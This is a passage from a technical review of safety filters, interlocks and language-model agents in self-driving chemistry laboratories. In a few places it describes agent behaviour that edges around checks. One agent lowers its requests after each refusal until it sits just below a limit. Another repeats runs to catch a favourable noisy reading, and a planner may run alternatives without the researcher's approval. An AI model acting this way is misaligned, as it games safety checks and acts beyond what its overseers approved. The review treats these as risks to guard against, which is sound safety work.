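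The policy adjusted the magnets more smoothly, which matters because erratic changes sometimes caused faults in their power supplies. But *Learning to Do or Learning While Doing* (Kaiser, Eichler and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that the policy occasionally made the magnet settings oscillate. The researchers didn't find the cause, and policies trained from other random starting points also produced oscillations. In simulated tests, though, when one magnet failed partway through, the policy used the others to restore the beam.

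The only safety constraints on either method were the permitted ranges and step sizes of the magnets. The study is therefore a good guide to speed and engineering effort, but gives little evidence about which method would be safer near a dangerous limit. Kaiser and colleagues recommend a trained policy for tasks that people repeat often on stable equipment, and Bayesian optimisation for new or changing equipment. Most chemical campaigns are closer to the second case.

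### Learning on the apparatus itself

Most demonstrations of safe learning on physical equipment are still small. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present AutoSafe, which blends a policy that seeks reward with one that protects the system, and gives the protective policy more influence as the risk rises. When a safety system overrides an action, the sudden change can disrupt learning, and the gradual blend avoids this. They tested AutoSafe on several simulated control tasks and a physical cart-pole, a cart that has to balance an upright pole.

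The cart-pole result is valuable because the agent learned online on real equipment. But when the pole falls, someone can stand it up again and let the agent continue, so the result doesn't show that the method could protect equipment that a single failure would destroy.

Other recent work uses hardware for purposes other than testing safe online learning. *EigenSafe* (2025) tests safe online learning in four simulated environments, including one where a running robot must keep its torso below a certain height. Its hardware experiment is a separate task in which a robot pours almonds into a pan. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) reports far fewer constraint violations on a robot arm and a humanoid, but it uses barrier functions to correct policies that are already trained.

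How fast equipment responds helps explain whether it can support online learning. *Microsecond-Latency Feedback at a Particle Accelerator by Online Reinforcement Learning on Hardware* (2024) concerns an accelerator that responds extremely fast. At ten microseconds per step, the 6 million steps that Kaiser and colleagues used for training would take one minute. The vessel's pump, at ten seconds per step, would need almost two years of continuous running to complete the same number, plus time to empty and clean the vessel.

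That makes ordinary deep reinforcement learning unrealistic for a single reactor, even ignoring safety. Kaiser and colleagues cite *Optimizing chemical reactions with deep reinforcement learning* (Zhou, Li and Zare, 2017) as a chemical application. But none of the hardware experiments described here involved an agent learning to feed a real reactor under a temperature limit.

A better use of reinforcement learning for the vessel would be to train a policy in a simulator that includes unreacted reagent, weak cooling and the pump's real limits. The laboratory could then freeze the policy and compare its proposed pump speeds with those of an ordinary controller that still runs the pump. If the laboratory later retrains the policy on data from real runs, it should repeat the comparison before letting the new version run the pump, because a small update can change what the policy does in states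 that the data don't cover.

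## Checking each action before it reaches the equipment

Even a carefully trained agent may request the wrong pump speed. A safety filter sits between the agent and the equipment, checks each request, and blocks or alters any that could lead to a breach of a safety limit. It needs only the request and the equipment's current state, so it works the same way for an optimiser, a neural-network policy or a language model. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, compare it to a driver-assistance system that can overrule a student driver. They also point out that keeping a system safe is generally easier than controlling it well.

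### Shields

A shield permits only actions that software has verified in advance against a finite model of the equipment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

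The software turns these facts into a game between the controller and the tank. The tank's level can change in any way the model allows, and the controller wins if it can avoid forbidden states for ever. The shield permits an action only if the controller can still win afterwards, however the level changes. The game has 602 states, few enough for the software to check them all. The shield doesn't let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and push the level past 99.

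Suppose the vessel's pump has to hold each speed for a minute. (The figures for the vessel are illustrative.) A minute at 5 mL/min warms the contents from 75 to 79.3 °C, or from 76 to 80.2 °C. A shield that works in whole degrees would therefore permit 5 mL/min up to 75 °C and block it above that.

The proof holds only if the equipment behaves as modeled. If the tank does something the model rules out, the game counts this as a win for the controller, so the shield's guarantee no longer holds. Finite models also grow quickly. Six quantities with 60 bands each give about 47 billion states, although the model can leave out anything irrelevant to the limit.

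### Predictive filters

Before each action, Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive filter searches for a sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the one the agent requested. The sequence must keep the equipment within its limits, stay where the model is reliable, and end in a state from which a simple backup controller can keep the equipment safe indefinitely. The filter applies the first action and then repeats the search.

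If a search fails, the filter follows the rest of the last successful plan, which already leads to the backup. Suppose the vessel's backup is a feed of 2 mL/min and the filter checks every ten seconds. At 79 °C, the filter would let the agent run the pump at 5 mL/min, because the contents would reach only 79.7 °C in ten seconds and the backup would then cool them.

That decision relies on a prediction with a margin of 0.3 °C. To allow for model error, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits along the planned path so that the whole run stays safe with a chosen probability. They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum. They warn in a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), that even small departures from the model can make such a filter fail. They add a second search that always has a solution because it tolerates temporary violations of the limits. This search steers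 the system back to states where the original filter works. The evidence for this recovery method is also numerical.

### Control barrier functions

Both of these filters may let the agent run at full speed until the last safe moment. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) notes that filters built around a safe set typically intervene only at its edge. A control barrier function instead limits how fast the system can approach the edge.

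The function h is positive inside the limit and zero at it. With a constant rate γ, the barrier condition is

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The smaller the margin h is, the more slowly it may shrink. At the limit, h is zero, so it may not shrink at all. A system that starts inside the limit and always meets this condition therefore stays inside.

For the vessel, let h = 80 − T and γ = 0.2 per minute. Putting the vessel's equation into the condition gives

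−2u + 0.1(T − 20) ≥ −0.2(80 − T), or u ≤ 7 − 0.05T

The highest permitted feed is 3.5 mL/min at 70 °C, 3.1 at 78 °C and 3.0 at 80 °C. The filter then finds the permitted feed nearest to the agent's request, u_agent:

minimise (u − u_agent)², subject to u ≤ 7 − 0.05T and 0 ≤ u ≤ u_max

where u_max is the pump's top speed. At 70 °C, a request for 5 mL/min becomes 3.5, while a request for 3 goes through unchanged. With one pump, the calculation amounts to taking the smaller of two numbers. With several pumps and limits it becomes a quadratic program, a type of optimisation that a computer can solve at every control step. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed this approach with cars in mind.

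Without the filter, a vessel at 70 °C with a feed of 5 mL/min would pass 80 °C in just over two minutes. The filter keeps the temperature below 80 °C however long the agent requests 5 mL/min, with the remaining gap halving about every three and a half minutes.

The choice of γ sets how early the filter steps in.

| Temperature | Feed limit, γ = 0.1 | Feed limit, γ = 0.2 | Feed limit, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
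| 50 °C | 3.0 mL/min | 4.5 mL/min | 16.5 mL/min |
| 70 °C | 3.0 mL/min | 3.5 mL/min | 7.5 mL/min |
| 78 °C | 3.0 mL/min | 3.1 mL/min | 3.9 mL/min |
| 80 °C | 3.0 mL/min | 3.0 mL/min | 3.0 mL/min |

At 0.1 per minute, the filter is just a fixed cap of 3 mL/min. At 1 per minute, it hardly restricts the agent until the last few degrees, which speeds up the run but leaves little room for error. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues propose a hybrid that turns a safe set into a barrier function, so engineers can design the set by established methods and still adjust the filter's caution with one parameter.

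### How a filter can fail

The most serious failure in a chemical vessel comes from reagent that hasn't reacted yet. The feed limit above assumes that reagent reacts on entry. Suppose instead that unreacted reagent reacts at about 13% per minute, so a steady feed of 2 mL/min leaves 15 mL unreacted. The vessel starts at 20 °C, the agent requests 5 mL/min throughout, and the filter cuts the feed according to the formula. The contents still pass 80 °C after about 22 minutes and peak at 82.3 °C. If the cooling failed at the peak, the 23 mL of unreacted reagent could heat the contents to about 129 °C, even with the pump off.

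A better barrier function counts the heat still to come. With m millilitres unreacted and 2 °C of heating per millilitre, let

h = 80 − T − 2m

This applies the 80 °C limit to the MTSR instead of to the current temperature. At 60 °C with 10 mL unreacted, h is zero and the feed limit is 2 mL/min. The slow-reacting vessel would then settle at 54 °C with a feed of 1.7 mL/min, a little over half the earlier rate. The slower feed is needed to survive a cooling failure, and the protection depends on how accurately m is estimated.

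Sensor errors can also let the vessel exceed its temperature limit. If the thermometer always reads 5 °C low, the original filter lets the vessel settle at 82.5 °C. A thermometer that lags by half a minute does no harm at γ = 0.2, because the filter slows the feed long before the temperature reaches the limit. At γ = 2, the agent can feed at 5 mL/min until the display shows about 78 °C. By then the contents are almost at 80 °C, and they overshoot to about 81 °C.

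A filter can also require a feed rate that the pump can't deliver. Suppose the jacket loses four fifths of its cooling and the pump clogs below 1 mL/min. With that little cooling, the highest safe feed at 80 °C is 0.6 mL/min, so no workable pump speed satisfies the filter's condition. The definition of a control barrier function rules this out by requiring a permitted action in every safe state, but somebody has to check that the requirement holds for the real pump and the weakest cooling.

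Two sensible limits may conflict in the same way. Suppose the contents must also stay above 75 °C to keep solids from blocking the outlet, and the total reagent must not exceed 30 mL. With γ = 0.2 for the lower limit as well, the filter requires a feed of at least 2.7 mL/min at 76 °C, but once the 30 mL is used up, the only permitted feed is zero. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that show in advance where a permitted action always exists. The tests cover linear systems, with an aircraft as the example. Real reactions are seldom linear, so the laboratory should also decide beforehand what the equipment does when the filter finds no answer. For this vessel, it should stop the pump, because a blocked outlet is easier to deal with than a runaway reaction, provided the vessel has another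 way to relieve pressure.

### What the agent learns from an altered action

A filter that changes the agent's actions also affects the data. Suppose the agent requests 5 mL/min, which would heat the contents to 120 °C, and the filter gradually reduces the feed to about 3 mL/min, which keeps them just below 80 °C. If the log records only the request, the agent wrongly learns that 5 mL/min is safe and attributes the resulting yield to that rate. Anyone who used those data to fit a safety model or set up a second vessel would make the same dangerous mistake.

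The log must therefore record the requested action, the action the equipment carried out, the limit that caused the change and the measured result. An optimiser should attribute the measured yield to the actual feed rate rather than the requested one. In reinforcement learning, designers must also choose what the agent learns about the action it requested but didn't carry out.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways for an agent to learn from a rejected action. The agent can assign the action a penalty, and so learn to avoid it without ever causing a breach. Or it can credit the action with the reward that the replacement earned, but then it has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, since the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Neither option guarantees a safe final policy, so the shield has to stay on after training. This is easy to forget when a policy has run for months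 without incident, even though the shield may be the reason.

A shield can avoid some of this confusion by giving the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, so its requests never need altering. Alternatively, the agent can rank several actions, and the shield runs the highest-ranked safe one. This preserves more of the agent's intention than an arbitrary replacement would.

### The Safe-SDL proposal

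In *Safe-SDL*, Zhang, Que and colleagues (2026) combine these ideas into a design for a whole self-driving laboratory. They start from the problem that a language model can write a command that is correct code but chemically dangerous, which they call the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". The design has three parts.

Zhang and colleagues start with operating limits, which they call the operational design domain. The term comes from self-driving vehicles, where it means the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself. In a laboratory, it is a list of constraints on temperatures, pressures, chemical combinations, robot positions and the order of steps. Barrier functions then correct commands during the run, using dedicated hardware separate from the planning software.

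The third part handles each command as a transaction, much as a bank's database either completes a transfer or cancels it. For a new feed schedule in the vessel, the steps would be:

1. Create the request and record the agent's reasons for it.
2. Lock the pump so that no other program can use it, and read all the sensors.
3. Simulate the full schedule, including the temperatures on the way to the final one.
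4. Test the simulated run against the limits.
5. Run the schedule, and abort if the measurements depart too far from the simulation.
6. Confirm that the vessel ended in the expected state, then release the pump.

A failed test or run cancels the transaction and leaves a record. The confirmation step detects when a pump has reported success without delivering anything, before the agent plans its next trial as if the delivery had worked.

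Zhang and colleagues report no hardware test. They describe a "documented intervention" in which an agent planned to add all the catalyst at once, a simulation predicted a spike to 300 °C, and the system made the agent replan with slow addition over 30 minutes. But they name no reaction or apparatus and give no measurements, so the case is only an illustration. In their version note, they leave "empirical deployment results" to future editions.

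*Safe-SDL* credits the intervention to a platform called UniLabOS, which runs real equipment. *UniLabOS* (2025) describes four physical demonstrations, including a two-step synthesis that made 5.3 g of product, but none involved stopping a thermal runaway. The closest to a safety intervention was in a demonstration that split water with electricity. The software switched the cell to a gentler mode to protect its catalyst when dissolved solids in the water reached 1,965 parts per million. UniLabOS also uses the acronym CRUTD for a different set of operations (create, read, update, transfer and delete) than Safe-SDL does, so its tests don't validate the six steps above.

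*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) provides better hardware evidence for the simulation step. The paper's system copies the current state of a robotic workcell into a simulator and runs each block of the agent's commands there first. In one case the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips, at least 72.0 mm across in total, into a trough 71.2 mm long. The simulator rejected the move, and the agent switched to seven tips.

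The same system failed to catch a flawed dilution. Each step should have halved the dye's concentration, but for most dyes it fell by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. Dye had settled at the bottom of the wells, and some pipette tips were pressing against the well floor. The simulator tracked volumes and positions, so it could not predict either problem. In these tests with dye and water, a missed error wastes a plate, but a simulator that omitted a side reaction in the vessel would likewise approve a feed schedule that the reaction made dangerous. For liquid-handling robots, *AEGIS* (2026) pairs checks on the code with monitoring of the physical run, which can catch some of what a simulation misses.

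Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) counted how often such checks intervened during a real campaign in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*. Their agent chose which samples to run on an instrument that separates mixtures and identifies the components by mass. The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. One would have started an injection before the researcher had enabled the agent, and three were identical calls that could have become an endless loop. The checks covered permissions, queues and budgets but, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, did not assess whether an experiment was chemically hazardous.

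Their campaign also showed that a limit could be changed without going through the approval step. The researcher wanted to raise the limit from 20 injections to 30, but the interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number went straight into the campaign record. Extra injections were harmless here, but a temperature limit needs stronger protection. *PUDA* (2026) describes software that connects agents to instruments and keeps device limits in places the agent can't rewrite during an experiment, such as reviewed driver code.

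### Interlocks, relief devices and emergency stops

Even a well-protected filter is software that relies on sensors, a model and a working computer. An interlock should work without any of the agent's software. For the vessel, it could be a second thermometer wired to a relay that cuts the pump's power at 75 °C. This interlock would limit the peak to about 76.5 °C in the slow-reacting run that reached 82.3 °C with the filter alone, as long as the cooling worked.

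Process engineers assess such protections with a layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of a hazardous event by the probability that each independent layer fails to stop it. Suppose the agent makes a request that would overheat the vessel in one run out of 10, and the filter and the interlock each miss one such request in 100. If they fail independently, the vessel overheats in one run out of 100,000. But if both use the same thermometer, and it reads far too low in one run out of 200, that fault disables both layers and the vessel overheats in at least one run out of 2,000.

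*The FLARE Facility* (2026) describes how a physics laboratory uses this method to protect its staff. Interlocks tie the experiment's power supplies to emergency-stop buttons and access controls, and people inside carry keys that account for them. The designers left out the usual break-glass key so that nobody can bypass the sequence in a hurry. In its analysis, the facility counts these physical safeguards and staff training as independent layers of protection.

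Relief devices act later and even more simply. A rupture disc bursts and a relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whether or not any computer is running. Zhang and colleagues recommend sizing these devices for any credible overpressure. The devices also have to discharge somewhere safe, because the vapour may be toxic or flammable.

An emergency stop depends on someone noticing the danger and reaching the button. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore treats it as a supplementary measure, in line with the machinery standard EN ISO 13850. The main protection in that design is a light curtain that stops the robot when anyone crosses it. The robot also has a software stop that uses a laser scanner, but the designers don't count it in the safety case because it isn't certified.

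The term "emergency stop" covers quite different mechanisms. On the research vehicle in *OpenPodcar2* (2026), letting go of a handheld trigger cuts the motor's power through a relay. A separate software stop halts the vehicle more gently, but only if the low-level electronics still work. In Liu and colleagues' system, the emergency stop is software that rejects further jobs, and they never used it during their campaign.

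Cutting all the power isn't always safe. The humanoid robot has to stop in a balanced stance, because it would fall over without power. In the vessel, the button should cut the feed but leave the stirrer and cooling water running, because stopping them could turn a manageable reaction into a runaway.

After a stop, the equipment should wait for a person. The humanoid design keeps the robot still until an operator clears the cause and acknowledges the stop, following the standards' rule against automatic restarts. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) applies a similar rule to an agent that supervises a laboratory robot. If the same fault occurs twice in a row, the system calls for a human. It stores the fault count on disk so restarting the server can't clear it.

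The agent's software should not be the only safeguard against hazards that can injure someone, or against events too fast for it to respond to. For example, the electrical heating method Zhang and colleagues mention passes 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds.

| Hazard (illustrative) | What software can add | Protection that must work without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast feeding overheats the vessel | A barrier function on the feed | A relay with its own thermometer that cuts the pump's power |
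| Cooling fails while reagent is unreacted | A limit on the estimated unreacted amount | A reagent supply too small to heat the contents past 80 °C |
| Pressure builds up behind a blockage | An early alarm and a pause | A relief valve or rupture disc |
| Someone reaches into the robot's workspace | Slower movement near people | A light curtain or door interlock |
| Toxic or flammable gas leaks | A halt to the campaign | A gas detector wired to the supply valve |

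The 30 mL cap in the second row needs the least equipment to enforce. A technician can put only 30 mL of reagent in the pump's reservoir before each run, so no command from the agent can exceed the cap.

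## Language-model agents that plan and run experiments

A limit on the amount of reagent in the reservoir protects the vessel only while the reservoir holds the reagent that the chemists tested. An optimiser that adjusts a feed rate can't change the reagent, but a language model (a neural network trained on text) can write a protocol that calls for a different one, a second addition or a warmer cooling jacket. AutoDNA's agents added a surfactant in this way. The methods described so far assume that people have listed the settings, written each limit as a formula and supplied a model that estimates its own uncertainty. A language-model agent may come with none of these.

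### What changes when a language model chooses

Experimental protocols are harder to check for safety than single numerical settings. A pump that runs at up to 5 mL/min in steps of 0.01 has 501 settings, and software can check each one against a limit. A protocol of ten steps, each drawn from 50 commands, has about 10¹⁷ versions, too many to check individually, even before the agent chooses quantities such as volumes and temperatures. SafeOpt also relies on a measure of how far a new setting is from a tested one. There is no obvious way to measure the distance between "add the catalyst, then heat" and "heat, then add the catalyst", although the order may determine whether the reaction runs away.

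People usually give the agent its limits in words. "Keep the reaction below 80 °C" could refer to the temperature of the reactor's contents or its jacket, to the peak or the final temperature, and to normal operation or a run in which the cooling fails. The code the model writes implements one interpretation, and its code for the same request next time may implement another.

A language-model agent's proposals also lack a reliable measure of uncertainty. A Gaussian process gives a standard deviation from which the laboratory can calculate a margin. A language model can write that it is 95% confident the contents will stay below 80 °C, but nothing guarantees that such statements come true 95% of the time. The laboratory can check by asking for a predicted range before each run and counting how many results fall outside it. If 10 of 50 results fall outside ranges that the agent called 95% certain,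 the laboratory should treat those ranges as about 80% certain. But keeping the risk over the whole campaign to 1% requires 99.98% confidence in each trial, and 50 runs are too few to check a claim that strong.

An agent may even make little use of its results. *La Agente Óptima* cites an experiment by Gupta and colleagues, who randomly shuffled the measured outcomes and found that the agent did about as well as before. Its choices apparently came from what the model had learned in training. In the vessel, an agent like this could see temperature peaks of 74, 77 and 79 °C and still raise the feed.

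### Answering questions about safety

Most published tests measure what models know. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) has 765 multiple-choice questions, based on protocols from OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, and 404 realistic scenarios in which a model has to find hidden dangers and decide how to respond. None of the 19 models tested was flawless, and the researchers recommend human oversight even for the best. The models adapted poorly to complicated scientific situations. Extra training on examples helped the smaller models considerably, but other advanced techniques helped surprisingly little.

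A model may know the rule about adding acid to water but fail to notice which beaker holds the acid. In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) call this kind of knowledge "paper safety" and test models on scenes from real laboratories. They recorded a workbench, a fume hood and a sink with a robot's head, torso and wrist cameras, and built 164 tasks around the images. The tasks range from harmless ones to ones so dangerous that the model should refuse. Models first answered multiple-choice questions, then had to identify the unsafe factors, explain the hazard and write a plan.

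Sun and colleagues report that scores dropped by an average of 32.0% from the multiple-choice questions to the open-ended safety test across 20 proprietary, 9 open-source and 3 robotics models. The table gives some of the models' scores, in per cent.

| | Multiple choice | Open-ended safety score | Plan score | Plans that passed | Accuracy on moderate- and high-risk tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
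| People | 92.0 | 87.3 | 88.4 | 85.4 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 86.6 | 50.0 | 67.1 |
| o3 | 78.5 | 48.5 | 79.3 | 40.2 | 54.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 73.7 | 42.1 | 77.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2 | 51.2 | 82.3 | 41.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 78.4 | 32.9 | 70.0 |

GPT-5.2's plans scored almost as well as people's on average, but only half passed, compared with 85% of people's. Plans that get most steps right but miss an important one would produce this pattern.

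Sun and colleagues conclude that models with explicit reasoning judge risk more accurately and consistently, but the scores only partly support this. Of the models in the table, the reasoning model o3 did best on multiple choice, but on the riskier tasks it scored well below GPT-4o, an older model without explicit reasoning. Much of the difficulty seems to be in seeing the hazard. GPT-5.2 answered 91.5% of the multiple-choice reasoning questions correctly but only 69.3% of the perception questions. This problem affects an agent that uses a camera to check that a valve is open, but not one that receives the vessel's temperature as a number.

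The scores in the table date from March 2026, and newer models have since replaced all of those tested. Two of the laboratory campaigns described below used a later model, Claude Opus 5. The percentages are a poor guide to how a current model would score, and only a new test could show whether the gap between the two kinds of question remains.

Neither benchmark involves operating physical equipment, so a model with a high score could still send the wrong command to a pump. Equipment that accepted only harmless commands would limit the harm that even a low-scoring model could do.

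### From a request to the instrument

*Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (2025) presents AILA, an agent that operates an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a fine tip across it. A planner takes a request in ordinary language and passes it to either an agent that runs the microscope or one that analyses the data. If neither can handle the request, the planner devises an alternative approach or recommends other actions.

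A planner can suggest an alternative to what the researcher requested, but it should get the researcher's approval before running it, even if the microscope accepts every command. The researcher may not want the alternative, and a wrong movement can drive the microscope's tip into the sample.

AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, writes protocols for a liquid-handling robot. It breaks a request into steps, calculates the quantities of each chemical, and checks and corrects its own work. According to the survey *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), AutoLabs's developers compared 20 configurations on five benchmark experiments and produced output ready for the hardware.

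That design can show which parts of the system help, such as whether self-correction is worth including, but it can't reliably reveal rare errors. A configuration that made a dangerous mistake in one protocol out of 100 would have a 95% chance of completing five experiments without making one. Self-correction also shares a weakness with two safety layers that use the same thermometer, because a model that misreads the request may misread it again when it checks the protocol.

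### Restricting what the agent can request

Designers can rely less on the model's judgement by limiting what it can send to the equipment. *PUDA* describes software that gives the agent a fixed set of commands. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* gives every device a file of its properties and limits, which the agent reads before using the device. Anthropic released the preview on 27 August 2026, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists*. In Liu and colleagues' system, a researcher approves a set of limits for each campaign.

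| Design | What code enforces | What the model only reads | What its use has shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PUDA* | Known commands, valid inputs, allowed ranges, and no driver changes during a run | Guides to safe operation and recovery | It works in several kinds of laboratory, but without a reported safety test |
| Anthropic's standard | Safety limits, by a mechanism that the announcement doesn't describe | The owner's description of the device | Faster set-up and some recovery from faults, with no reported attempt to exceed a limit |
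| Liu and colleagues | Approved wells, method, injection volume and number of injections | How to interpret results and choose the next well | 20 injections within the limits, and 12 refusals, none of them over an approved limit |

*Fixed commands.* A driver is the code that turns a command into a device's movements. In *PUDA*, engineers write and review the drivers, and each command does one thing, such as dispensing a stated volume. An agent may help rewrite a driver between runs, but the new version must pass review before other agents can use it.

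A range check on each command can still miss a dangerous combination. Suppose, for illustration, that the driver for the vessel allows feed rates up to 2.9 mL/min and jacket temperatures up to 40 °C. With a feed of 2.5 mL/min and the jacket at 20 °C, the contents settle at 70 °C. With 1 mL/min and the jacket at 40 °C, they settle at 60 °C. An agent that requests 2.5 mL/min and a 40 °C jacket passes both checks, and the contents heat up toward 90 °C. To prevent this, the laboratory needs a rule that covers both settings together, or a safety filter that monitors the temperature. *PUDA* leaves such protection to drivers, interlocks and people, and doesn't claim to certify that the chemistry is safe.

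In Anthropic's standard, the driver uses simple commands such as "read" and "write", so an agent can operate devices from different makers in the same way. The owner describes a device in ordinary language or answers an agent's questions about it. The driver turns these descriptions into a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an operator can adjust and which safety limits apply. Much of this information used to exist only in paper manuals or in someone's memory, so putting it in a file is an improvement.

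It also means that one mistake can affect more of the system. If the owner says in the interview that the limit is 90 °C when it is 80 °C, the agent will plan for temperatures up to 90 °C, and the driver may well allow them. Someone should check the file against the equipment's own documentation before an agent uses it.

Agents can save a series of commands as a program, which then runs faster than the model can reason. Claude, Anthropic's model, learned to align a laser by adjusting it and watching the beam through a camera, then wrote a script that did the whole job as one command. While such a script runs, no model reasons about each step, so limits in the driver matter more. One pilot partner, the quantum-computing company QuEra, reports that a controller developed by an agent restores a laser to its exact frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. Anthropic plans to build further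 safety evaluations with its partners before it makes the standard open source.

Liu and colleagues tested their system on a search for the best oxidant for making an azo dye. The agent proposed six oxidant systems at four strengths each, plus four controls. Chemists reviewed the design, and people prepared the 28 mixtures by hand. The agent then decided the order in which an instrument would analyse them. The agent also drafted the limits for the campaign. The researcher approved them once and separately switched on the agent's access, and software checked every later request against the approved version. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted almost eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 wells for measurement and analysed 16 results.

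None of the 12 refusals concerned the approved limits, because the agent never asked for an unapproved method or exceeded its allowed number of injections. The physical campaign is therefore good evidence that the access rules work, but it did not test the limits. A test would need the agent, or a program in its place, to send requests that break each limit in turn.

After each refusal, the agent received an error message and changed its approach, as its instructions told it to. That is sensible when the software refuses because the instrument is busy. But when a request exceeds a temperature limit, an agent that keeps lowering the temperature until the software accepts it will end up at or just below the limit. A laboratory could pause the campaign after a few such refusals and have someone check what the agent is trying to do.

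The size of a limit may also affect how the agent searches. Liu and colleagues replayed the campaign on recorded data, varying the number of injections the agent was allowed. Under tighter limits, the agent typically measured the best mixture at about its seventh injection. When the limit allowed it to measure every well, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best mixture at its 21st. They ran this last version only once, so the effect needs confirmation.

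### Letting an optimiser choose the trials

A laboratory can also let the language model set up the campaign and leave the choice of trials to Bayesian optimisation. In *La Agente Óptima*, a researcher states the goal in ordinary language. One agent interprets it, and a specialist agent writes a program that runs the campaign. A separate service stores the results, fits the statistical model and picks each trial. The program repeats the loop without calling the language model until a result needs interpreting or the plan has to change.

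This arrangement provides the missing uncertainty estimates, because the service records the predicted result and its uncertainty for each suggestion. It also lets a laboratory replace the ordinary Bayesian optimisation used in the campaigns with a method like SafeOpt, if someone supplies the starting safe set and the other assumptions that method needs.

The team ran a light-driven reaction on a robotic flow-chemistry platform for five days. Over 23 experiments, the yield rose from 30.0% in the best starting run to 58.8%. Software on the robot's computer rejected conditions that the hardware could not provide, and a technician had to confirm the layout of the vials before any chemistry began. In another campaign on the same reaction and platform, people directed the optimisation for 50 experiments and reached a yield of 70.9%. They were also ahead, at 63.9%, when the two campaigns had spent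 the same amount on consumables.

Only two of the agent's experiments gave no product, compared with 27 in the human-directed campaign, and its campaign cost 13% less, even including language-model fees. Its first six experiments were deliberately varied and informed by chemistry, which may have helped it avoid conditions that give no product. With only one campaign on each side, it is hard to separate that effect from luck or from the agent taking fewer risks, which would also explain its lower yield.

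In *La Agente Óptima*, Cooper and colleagues (2026) let a language model choose the experiments in a search for a catalyst with 25 adjustable quantities. The model concentrated on a narrow group of formulations and made reasoning errors that people found only by inspecting its work. A team of experts tried more varied formulations and found a better catalyst within the same limit of 160 experiments. The experts spent 34.7 person-hours thinking and the model about one hour, though people would have to spend some of the time saved checking the model's work.

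### A physical comparison

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for language models. A robot mixed red, yellow and blue food colouring with water and measured how much light the mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. The task was to match a target. For each of three targets, the team ran two campaigns of 48 mixtures each, one with Bayesian optimisation and one with an agent based on Claude Opus 5. The agent could write and run its own analysis code.

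| Target | Mixtures needed, Bayesian optimisation | Mixtures needed, agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | Not reached in 48 | 11 |

The agent was faster every time, but part of its lead came from how the campaigns began. Bayesian optimisation had to start with 12 random mixtures, while the agent chose to start with five, an equal mixture and the four pure liquids. Without these opening mixtures, Bayesian optimisation needed 9 mixtures to the agent's 5 for the first target, and 22 to 18 for the second. By the end of the campaign, Bayesian optimisation had matched the second target more closely than the agent had. Bayesian optimisation's failure on the third target is harder to discount, although a single run with mostly default settings is weak evidence about the method in general. Qin and colleagues say that a more confident conclusion needs more experiments.

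The prompt called the quantities x and y and never mentioned colour, so the agent couldn't use any knowledge of dyes. It succeeded by fitting curves to the measurements and changing the type of curve when one fitted badly. This suggests that the problem Gupta and colleagues found is not inevitable, and that an agent with analysis tools and only the data to go on can make good use of both.

Once the remaining error was mostly noise, the agent repeated almost identical mixtures to try to get a better reading by chance, which would be dangerous near a safety limit. Suppose a feed rate takes the vessel to 81 °C, just above its limit of 80 °C, and the thermometer's random error has a standard deviation of 1 °C. One run has a 16% chance of giving a reading of 80 °C or less. If the agent repeats the run ten times and keeps the lowest reading, the chance is 82%. The laboratory should make the agent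 use every reading, as a Gaussian process does.

The only safety constraint in the dye test was the volume of the well. The test provides evidence about efficiency, and Qin and colleagues chose the task because a bad mixture does no harm.

### When the model writes a constraint wrongly

Any method for picking trials can respect only the constraint it is given. If the language model writes that constraint incorrectly, SafeOpt's proof applies to the wrong limit, and a safety filter will enforce the wrong limit as strictly as it would the right one.

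A campaign in *La Agente Óptima* shows how one such mistake can affect later experiments. The agent had to find a mixture of ethanol and a detergent whose droplets met a surface at an angle of 65°. The search range went up to 60% ethanol, but the stock solutions and the size of the wells allowed only about 50%. When the optimiser suggested 60%, the robot could not make the mixture. The program the agent had written recorded an angle of 180°, as though the mixture had been tested and had performed as badly as possible. The optimiser's next eight suggestions were all below 20% ethanol.

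Later, two measurements failed between 30% and 36% ethanol, close to the best results so far. A light behind the droplets had shifted slightly, so the camera software could no longer find their outlines. The program recorded 180° for these as well, which steered the search away from the most promising region. Floor padding can mislead an optimiser in the same way.

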